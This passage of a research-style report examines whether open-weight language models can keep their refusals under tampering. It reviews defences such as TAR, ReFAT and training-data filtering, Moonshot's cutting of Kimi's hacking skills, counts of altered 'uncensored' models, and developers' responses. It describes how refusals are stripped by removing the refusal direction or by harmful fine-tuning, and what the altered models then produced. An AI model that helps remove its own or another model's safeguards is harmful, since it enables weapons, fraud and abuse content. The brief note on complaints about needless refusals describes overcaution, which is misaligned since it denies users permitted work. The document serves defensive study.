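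*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account by ndurner, a contest participant, reports that another team got around this ranking. The team explained why its attack worked by examining the model's internal activity, which required the weights. The attack also worked on the closed o4-mini. This is good evidence that studying an open-weight model can expose flaws in a closed one, which benefits attackers or defenders depending on who acts first.

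### No general successor so far

OpenAI has apparently not released another general open-weight model since gpt-oss. It released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, but that model is a filter. Its list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes GPT-5.6 and several versions of GPT-6, but no open-weight model.

OpenAI has not released a successor to gpt-oss, so whether the contest and the later studies changed a later release can't yet be tested. The only outside research that OpenAI is documented to have responded to was on other companies' models, mainly Llama, and it responded before anyone outside had examined its own. If OpenAI does publish a successor, researchers could repeat the attacks from *Strong but Brittle* on it and measure how much retraining it takes to remove its refusals. The successor's model card would show whether OpenAI credits any of the contest's findings.

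## Experiments on weights that resist tampering, and whether releases use them

OpenAI measured how dangerous an altered gpt-oss could be because it had no way to stop people from altering the model. Tamper-resistant safeguards, which survive deliberate changes to the weights, would more directly address the finding that safeguards can be removed. Researchers have tried two approaches. Hardening trains a finished model so that later harmful training fails or becomes harder. Filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes less dangerous knowledge. Filtering has resisted tampering better in published tests, but there is little sign that open-weight releases use either approach thoroughly.

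### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known hardening method is TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first gave Llama 3 8B an ordinary safeguard that suppressed its knowledge of subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They then simulated a short fine-tuning attack meant to restore that knowledge, measured how well it worked, and adjusted the pre-attack weights to make such an attack less effective. They repeated this for 750 rounds with varied attacks. The training also kept the model's handling of ordinary text close to what it had been.

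When the researchers' training rewarded large errors after an attack, the simulated attacker struggled for a few steps and then recovered. The attacker failed throughout when the training instead rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions over many possible words.

The researchers tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks in each field, typically 500 steps long (a step is one update of the weights). The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

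| Field | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | Ordinary knowledge, original to TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 to 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 to 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 to 60.7 |

In biology, the attacks recovered about a sixth of what TAR had suppressed, compared with about 86% for RMU, an earlier method. But TAR lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer whose models compete on such scores.

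TAR did much less to protect refusals, which the removal experiments targeted. After fine-tuning attacks, the hardened model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of HarmBench requests according to the paper's results table, or 61.7% according to its text. The ordinary Llama 3 8B did so for 72.5%. Hardening also lowered the model's conversation score on MT-Bench from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Training without the refusal direction

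Three months after Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction, *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presented a defence against the direction's removal. All four researchers worked at Meta or had been interns there. They trained models to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction was missing, so that refusing would come to depend on other parts of the internal activity. The direction shifts as the weights change, so they recalculated it throughout training.

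The researchers tested the method, ReFAT, on models from Meta, Mistral and Google. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model answered after they removed the direction, averaged over three automated graders.

| Model | Original | After more ordinary refusal training | After ReFAT | General knowledge score, original to ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 | 65.9 to 65.2 |
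| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 | 58.9 to 58.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 | 52.0 to 52.4 |

ReFAT barely reduced these models' general knowledge. It also needed little extra computing, about a tenth of what two comparable defences used. With ReFAT, Mistral 7B answered 88.4% of harmless questions that sound alarming, down from 92.4%, but ordinary refusal training had the same effect. Llama 3 8B did not become more likely to refuse such questions.

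Yu and colleagues did not test ReFAT against fine-tuning, which removes refusals just as easily. They also found that the hardened Llama was less safe when a prompt led it to answer in a language other than English, perhaps because they calculated the refusal direction from English requests.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) proposed training models to give longer responses when they refuse, with a neutral overview of the topic, a clear refusal and a brief ethical reason. Most refusals are short and alike, which may be why a model comes to represent them in one direction. After the attack removed this direction, the retrained Llama 2 7B still refused 92.7% of harmful requests, and two small Qwen2.5 models refused 90.9% and 96.7%. The attack also lowered the Llama model's general knowledge score from 46.4 to 41.8 and the smaller Qwen model's from 59.6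 to 54.4.

More recent defences try to spare developers the extra training. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edited a model's weights to make the refusal direction harder to find. This raised Llama 3 8B's refusal score after an attack by only 2.16 points. Gemma 2 9B gained 14.7 points but lost more of its general ability, and its rate of harmful output stayed about the same. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) also works on a finished model, and notes that most earlier defences against removing the refusal direction have to be applied during training.

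### How the defences did in other people's tests

In 2026, Hossain and colleagues broke the safeguards of five hardened versions of Llama 3 8B, including TAR and ReFAT. They used the weights that each defence's inventors had published, so the failures can't have come from a faulty copy of the method.

More likely, the inventors had tested against too few attacks, or used weaker versions of them. They had also used different measures of success, which makes their claims hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other teams attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

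*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the paper led by Qi that OpenAI later cited, came out four months after TAR and warned against relying too heavily on methods like it in their current state. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) decided not to use TAR as a point of comparison in *Deep Ignorance*. They said it was delicate and required a lot of computation, and noted that two earlier studies had found it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

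Defences built to stop fine-tuning can also fail against attacks that don't use fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used simpler, well-known methods on models with such defences and raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. For the same reason, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that surviving harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete definition of tamper resistance.

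Better measurement may at least make claims about tamper resistance more reliable. *TamperTest* tracks a model's safety and ability throughout an attack instead of only before and after, which should show whether a safeguard fails all at once or gradually.

Hardening weights has made some attacks slower or less effective, but not enough to matter much to a determined attacker. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more.

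### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Fine-tuning easily removes a model's refusals because the knowledge it refuses to share is still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested what happens if the model never learns that knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

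They filtered the data in two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of biological terms and passed those that contained fewer than two, about 92% of the total. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then select which of the remaining documents to remove.

The team compared two versions of the filter. The stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final training phase. The milder version filtered the main data the same way but used both stages on the final-phase data, removing 4.96% of it. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

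The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests, in which a model could not compare the possible answers.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models still resisted substantially, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore their biology knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. Filtering could therefore protect a company that adapts a model carelessly as well as slow down an attacker.

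Teaching the models false biology was much less effective. The team had a chatbot rewrite the scientific text used in the fine-tuning attacks to include errors, then added the altered text to the final stage of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing.

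OpenAI's milder filtering for gpt-oss, which halved some biology datasets, did not substantially change test results. The two experiments differ in many ways, but their results suggest that a filter has to remove nearly all the relevant material to work.

### What filtering cannot stop

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, and the two defences together did best overall, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied information at the same time. This weakness matters less when the information is easy to find, because a person who can find the passage can also read it without a model.

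Filtering also doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests. When other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not from developing general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which need no special knowledge.

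An attacker could therefore remove a filtered model's refusals as easily as before, but the resulting model would lack the knowledge to give much help with dangerous requests. Dombrowski and colleagues used a score that combines willingness and knowledge. If filtering reduced a model's accuracy on related questions from 85% to the 25% expected from guessing, its score would drop from about 0.81 to 0.24, even if it still complied with 95% of dangerous requests.

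It is unclear how long this protection would last against a serious attacker. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps cost only about $200, whereas OpenAI planned for an attacker with a budget in the millions. Good data is harder to get than computing time. The biology text in the experiment came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. With filtering, an attacker therefore needs expertise and data as well as a rented GPU.

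The models were also small and fairly weak. The largest open-weight models now have hundreds of times as many parameters. The team stopped training its models soon after they could answer half the questions on a standard biology test. The same post says its author knows of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with a model's size.

### Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot reported using a form of filtering on a model near the frontier. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). During this further training, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general data and to security exercises in a later stage of training (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both from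 the training of the version it intended to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts to measure their effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the version without cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the release version solved 81%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

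Moonshot's filtering achieved less than *Deep Ignorance*, probably for two reasons. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so anything K3 had learned about hacking earlier was still in the weights. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep and improve. The altered gpt-oss also showed this dependence, since it failed at hacking mostly because it lacked general skills. Filtering may therefore work better for biology, where specific facts matter more, than for cybersecurity.

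The cuts made a difference by Moonshot's own standard, which was that its open weights should not extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks, and the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it. Moonshot also said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But a model that solves four fifths of such tasks is dangerous in the wrong hands, whatever its competitors can do. Outsiders can test the released weights, but they cannot compare the model before and after the cuts without the version that Moonshot kept.

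Outside scrutiny may have contributed to the cuts in hacking ability. In July 2026 two government institutes, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. Constantin also describes pressure from Washington, where the White House had accused the company of using banned chips, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) mentions growing public fear of AI-powered hacking. The reported reasons for the cuts, however, are Moonshot's own measurements and its release principle. Their timing relative to the experiments on removing refusals is a coincidence, because the cuts reduced what the model can do without making its refusals any harder to remove.

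### Adoption by Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Google

Meta had the best opportunity to release a hardened model. Its own researchers cited the outside work on the refusal direction, built a defence against removal of that direction and showed that the defence worked on Llama 3 8B. Their paper is as clear a stated response to outside findings as any in the public record. But outside tests found no Llama weights that resisted tampering, and even the hardened research copies failed. Those tests did not include Llama 4, the first new Llama generation after the paper. Meta did not say in its announcement of Muse Spark Open whether the model's extra safety training involved hardening.

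OpenAI also knew about this research. Wallace and colleagues cited both TAR and the paper that warned against relying on it too much. They called for new ways to prevent certain kinds of training, which suggests they did not consider existing methods good enough for gpt-oss.

More developers say they filter their training data. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that had publicly mentioned removing harmful content from training data. None had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. The list, which was not a full survey, did not include Mistral.

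The models' test scores give some idea of how thorough the filtering was. If a developer had removed biology as strictly as *Deep Ignorance* did, its model should do badly on questions about that material. In Meta's own tests, Muse Glimmer and Google's Gemma 4 31B each answered roughly 86% of such questions correctly. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest option, but guessing doesn't explain scores this high. Meta and Google evidently did not remove the wider field, though they may have filtered narrower and more dangerous material that these questions don't cover.

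The filtering at Meta, OpenAI and Google therefore only coincided in time with the outside findings. Companies have many reasons to remove harmful text, and OpenAI took its biology filters from GPT-4o, a closed model.

### Why adoption is rare

Lost capability is a good explanation for why developers haven't used TAR, which lowered general-knowledge scores by more than ten points, but a poor one for ReFAT, which lowered them by less than one. Filtering takes little compute, but it is risky because a developer has to choose the filter before the most compute-intensive part of training and may have to train the model again if the filter removed too much. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their own filters removed a lot of text and could have affected the models in ways that standard tests miss.

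The weak guarantee is probably the bigger obstacle to using ReFAT. ReFAT blocks one easy way to remove refusals, but fine-tuning can still remove them. A developer that used it could not truthfully tell the public that the refusals were hard to remove. If the developer made that claim anyway, researchers would probably disprove it within weeks, and the developer would look worse than if it had promised nothing.

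Developers also publish weights so that people can change them. A biology start-up that trains a model on its own research does something very similar to what an attacker would do, so a defence against attackers may well hinder the start-up too. Filtering the training data causes a related problem, because the material that helps with weapons also helps with vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could filter out this material, then give trusted customers access to it in a separate library. A developer that publishes the weights cannot restrict such a library to trusted users.

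Legal liability could affect whether developers use these defences. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that American tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a company whose model is easy to adapt for harmful uses may be breaching that duty. The argument is weak while the available defences fail under testing. It would be stronger for filtering training data if someone showed that filtering works on a large model without making the model less useful.

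## Altered copies in circulation and what developers said about them

Outsiders have not found an open-weight model from any major developer that keeps its refusals when tampered with, so anyone who wants an altered version can make or download one. More than a thousand accounts have published such versions. If this worried the developers, their public replies and their decisions about which weights to release should show it.

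### The Financial Times and Alice investigation

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested altered versions of models from Meta and Google. The Financial Times used a publicly available program to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' republication of the investigation. The altered model then answered questions the original had refused, including one about a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing card details and produced stories about child sexual abuse.

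The article gives examples but no refusal rates, and it does not report whether experts checked the answers. It therefore adds little to the earlier removal experiments' evidence on whether refusals can survive. It is more useful on how much skill an attacker needs. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removing refusals used to take a more informed and persistent person and is now "much easier for the average person".

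The claim about hardware is hard to interpret. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes uncompressed, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory can hold. The newspaper probably used a compressed copy, a rented machine or an unusually large computer.

The program's creator told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. The creator also reported removing the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. All three figures come from the creator, who has an interest in showing that the program works and is popular.

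### Independent counts

Researchers have counted altered models on Hugging Face in several ways.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's creator | 2025 to May 2026 | Models made with one program | Over 3,500 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies of those models | 8,164 |
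| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Up to about March 2025 | Altered models of all kinds | 11,598 |

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count. It counted 3,471 models made by every method over 26 months, so the total's closeness to the creator's figure of 3,500 is a coincidence. It found about 89 new originals a month before the program came out and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. It attributed slightly more than half of the recent ones to the program. If that share held throughout those four and a half months, the program had produced roughly 800 originals by early March.

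Two more months of growth would explain part of the gap between 800 and 3,500. Also, more than a third of all the originals were made with tools that 10a Labs could not identify. The creator's figure is easiest to believe if it includes compressed copies, which other people make so that a model will run on ordinary computers.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports far more altered models than 10a Labs, although its data ends a year earlier. It used an automated method to find models resembling a small set of known examples, whereas 10a Labs searched for telltale words and went through the accounts of known producers. A keyword search misses altered models whose names don't indicate the change, while a search by resemblance may pick up models that never had refusals to remove. 10a Labs used an AI model to do the sorting, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The exact totals are therefore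 uncertain, but both counts put the number of altered models in the thousands.

Meta's Llama models make up roughly three in ten of the entries that 10a Labs found, about the same share as Alibaba's Qwen models, and Mistral's models make up nearly one in ten. Meta therefore had at least as much reason as any other Western developer to notice what people were doing with its models.

Altered models are also hard to withdraw because each has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, usually in other people's accounts. Three accounts published 52% of these copies. One of the three disappeared from Hugging Face with its 936 copies after 10a Labs' data collection, but versions of the same models remain available elsewhere.

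### What the download counts show

The number of users may be lower or higher than the thirteen million downloads. Automated systems account for many of the downloads, as with Prompt Guard, and one person may download several versions of a model before keeping one. But a single download can also supply a service with thousands of customers.

The average number of downloads per model is also misleading. The models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. But the tenth most popular model alone had about 2.6 million, so the top ten accounted for at least a seventh of the total. Most of the others must have had far fewer downloads than the average.

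A download also doesn't show why the user wanted the model. Llama 2 and gpt-oss both drew complaints about needless refusals, and a crime novelist or a security tester might choose an altered model because it refuses less often. Altered models do not always comply with unsafe requests. A 2025 study of 8,608 of them by Sokhansanj, as summarised by 10a Labs, found that they complied 74.1% of the time.

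The best available evidence about what people use altered models for comes from the software they have built on them. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classified the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all projects.

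The 25% is a share of projects and doesn't measure how much each one is used. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) in total, or about seven each, so many of them probably have few users. The 25% could also understate criminal use, since criminals have good reason not to publish their code. None of these counts measures actual crimes or injuries.

People created about 30 projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before the program that made removal easy came out, and 10a Labs links the increase to services that made altered models simpler to install. How easily people can run an altered model therefore seems to matter more than how easily they can make one. This weakens the case for safeguards that only make removal harder, because once one person publishes an altered model, others can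 use it without repeating the work.

### The replies from Google, Meta and GitHub

Google told the Financial Times that this way of removing refusals was "a known technical challenge facing all open models". That is accurate, since researchers have removed refusals from every family of open-weight models they have seriously tested. But researchers had described the technique two years earlier, in 2024, and shown that it worked on Gemma. Later that year, a team mostly at Meta published ReFAT, a partial defence that also worked on Gemma. Google did not say whether it had tried anything similar.

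Google added that its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch "to help prevent these kinds of troubling examples". Evaluating a model as released cannot prevent an altered copy from answering. Testing altered versions as well could help, if Google held back any model whose altered versions were too dangerous. Google did not mention such tests in its reply, even though OpenAI's researchers had criticised it in 2025 for testing only the released version.

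Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company told the newspaper that Meta assesses its open models under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and does not release those that pose a "catastrophic" risk without sufficient safeguards. This describes the policy correctly, but the policy did not apply to Llama 3.3, the model the newspaper had altered. Meta released that model in December 2024, two months before the first version of the framework. Meta published the current version on April 8, 2026, and had not released an open-weight model under it when the investigation appeared. The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not address stories about child abuse.

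Meta said in the model card for Muse Glimmer, the first open model after the investigation, that the model fell outside the framework. Muse Spark Open, released in October, is a better test. In the framework, Meta commits to updating a model's safety report promptly when the model moves from closed to open release. But Meta published the weights before the full evaluation report, so people could download and alter the model before they could read the report.

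GitHub replied that it bans material that directly supports active attacks, but allows source code that could be used to develop malware because of its educational value. It did not specifically address programs that remove a model's safeguards. Hugging Face, which hosts most of the altered models in these counts, had flagged 16.52% of those in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* as unsuitable for some audiences, but flagged models remain available.

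Alice had not told Meta, Google or GitHub about its findings before sharing them with the newspaper. Robust Intelligence reported its Prompt Guard bypass to Meta, which later repaired the filter. Advance notice would probably have made less difference in Alice's case, since the developers already knew about the weakness and had no complete remedy. None of the replies announced a change to a model, so the investigation itself is graded "no visible response".

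### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

A developer that cannot make refusals permanent can decline to publish the weights. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it ran the model in its own assistant and offered a private preview to selected partners. Kahn (2026) reported in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta hoped to open-source future versions. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", but this conclusion did not cover a downloadable model.

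Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later gave a safety reason, telling Bloomberg that the model had raised concerns during early training, "particularly around bio risk", according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. The article adds, in its own words, that Meta could not safely contain these risks in an open release.

That reason is consistent with Meta's earlier rating of the model as "high risk" before safeguards. It is also consistent with an earlier podcast interview, quoted by Dataconomy, in which Zuckerberg said Meta would stop open-sourcing its models if their abilities changed qualitatively and release no longer seemed responsible. Both explanations concern what the model can do, and neither Wang's quoted words nor Zuckerberg's mention people removing safeguards.

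The argument for keeping Muse Spark closed may depend on people being able to retrain downloaded copies to remove refusals. If refusals survived in those copies, Meta could have relied on them more heavily in an open release. But Meta also relied on monitoring users, which it can't do with downloaded copies, even unaltered ones. The decision therefore counts as a coincidence in time. It would count as a matched change if Meta had said it withheld the weights because people could retrain the model.

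### Why Meta opened a later version

On August 10, 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) notes that Meta had launched version 1.2 with closed weights five days earlier. Meta also announced a new board structure for overseeing model releases.

Zuckerberg's essay that day justified open release on political and economic grounds. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models had to compete with Chinese ones. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes the essay as calling the balance of power "the foundation of safety". On this view, wide access to capable models is itself a protection, which may explain why the essay's case for openness does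 not depend on models still refusing harmful requests after being altered.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September. It had not decided whether to publish that version's weights but still planned to publish those of 1.2, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On October 15, about nine weeks after promising open weights, Meta released them under a new name, Muse Spark Open, which caused some confusion. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that many observers took the model for a version of 1.3 that safety training had damaged. Lambert considers it much more likely to be version 1.2 with extra safety training. The title of PyTorch's announcement supports this. If so, the extra training lowered the model's score on an independent index of ability by only about one point.

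According to the model card, as Lambert quotes it, Meta did this training to make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta was therefore preparing for people who run the model without filters, which releasing the weights makes possible. But someone can leave out the filters without changing the model, and resisting that person's prompts is much easier than resisting retraining. In the same announcement, Meta encouraged developers to tune the model further. Only timing links the extra training to the findings on removing refusals.

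Three days before this release, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Wang said Meta would generally not open-source its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*). This is Meta's clearest statement of its release policy, but it leaves unclear which dangers Meta has in mind and whether "capabilities" refers to dangerous abilities or a commercial lead.

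### OpenAI's delay in July 2025

OpenAI announced its open-weight model in March 2025 and postponed it indefinitely in July. The heise article *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that chief executive Sam Altman said more safety tests were necessary.

Altman may have meant the malicious fine-tuning tests, which were still under way when Kimi K2 came out that month. If so, the delay resulted from OpenAI's stated response to the research on removing refusals. But OpenAI's public explanation, that it could not take the weights back, would apply even to a model whose refusals nobody could remove. The delay can therefore only be said to coincide in time with the research, though more closely than Meta's decisions did.

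Competition is a poor explanation for the delay, since waiting gave Chinese developers more time to attract users, but a better one for the eventual release. heise interpreted gpt-oss as an attempt to stand up to Chinese models, and Altman presented it as a foundation built in the United States on democratic values.

### Regulation, revenue and competition

Two articles connect Meta's decisions with European law. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open models from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". Constantin argues that this exemption rewards a company for opening a weaker model and keeping its best one closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) also says the strategy fits the law.

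The licence makes this explanation doubtful for Muse Spark Open. According to Lambert, companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to build products on the model, and all users must accept restrictions on how they use it. A model on those terms is unlikely to count as free and open. Muse Glimmer, which has a standard open-source licence, is more likely to qualify for the exemption. In any case, saving some paperwork would be a weak reason to give away a model that cost so much to train.

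Revenue explains more about Meta's release decisions. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* recalls Zuckerberg's argument that giving Llama away did not hurt Meta because it earns its money from advertising. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a stake in Wang's former company, Scale AI, and billions more on researchers, which gave it a stronger reason to charge for its best models. The licence for Muse Spark Open follows the same logic. It lets small developers use the model for free but allows Meta to negotiate payment from large companies.

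Competition best explains the timing of the release. Between April and October, Chinese companies released Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both of which Lambert ranks above Muse Spark Open. By October Meta also had two newer models, so publishing version 1.2 gave away little of its lead. Meta stood to gain influence, and Kitson reports that Wang welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using the model.

Safety reasoning could have led to the same decision. Once stronger models are public, a weaker one adds less to what an attacker can do, so Meta could have considered the original Muse Spark too dangerous to open in April and version 1.2 acceptable in October. Meta's April risk rating also shows that it did not invent the safety concern later to excuse a commercial choice. If Meta opens Muse Spark 1.3 after rivals catch up, without reporting how dangerous a retrained copy would be, competition will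 be the more convincing explanation.
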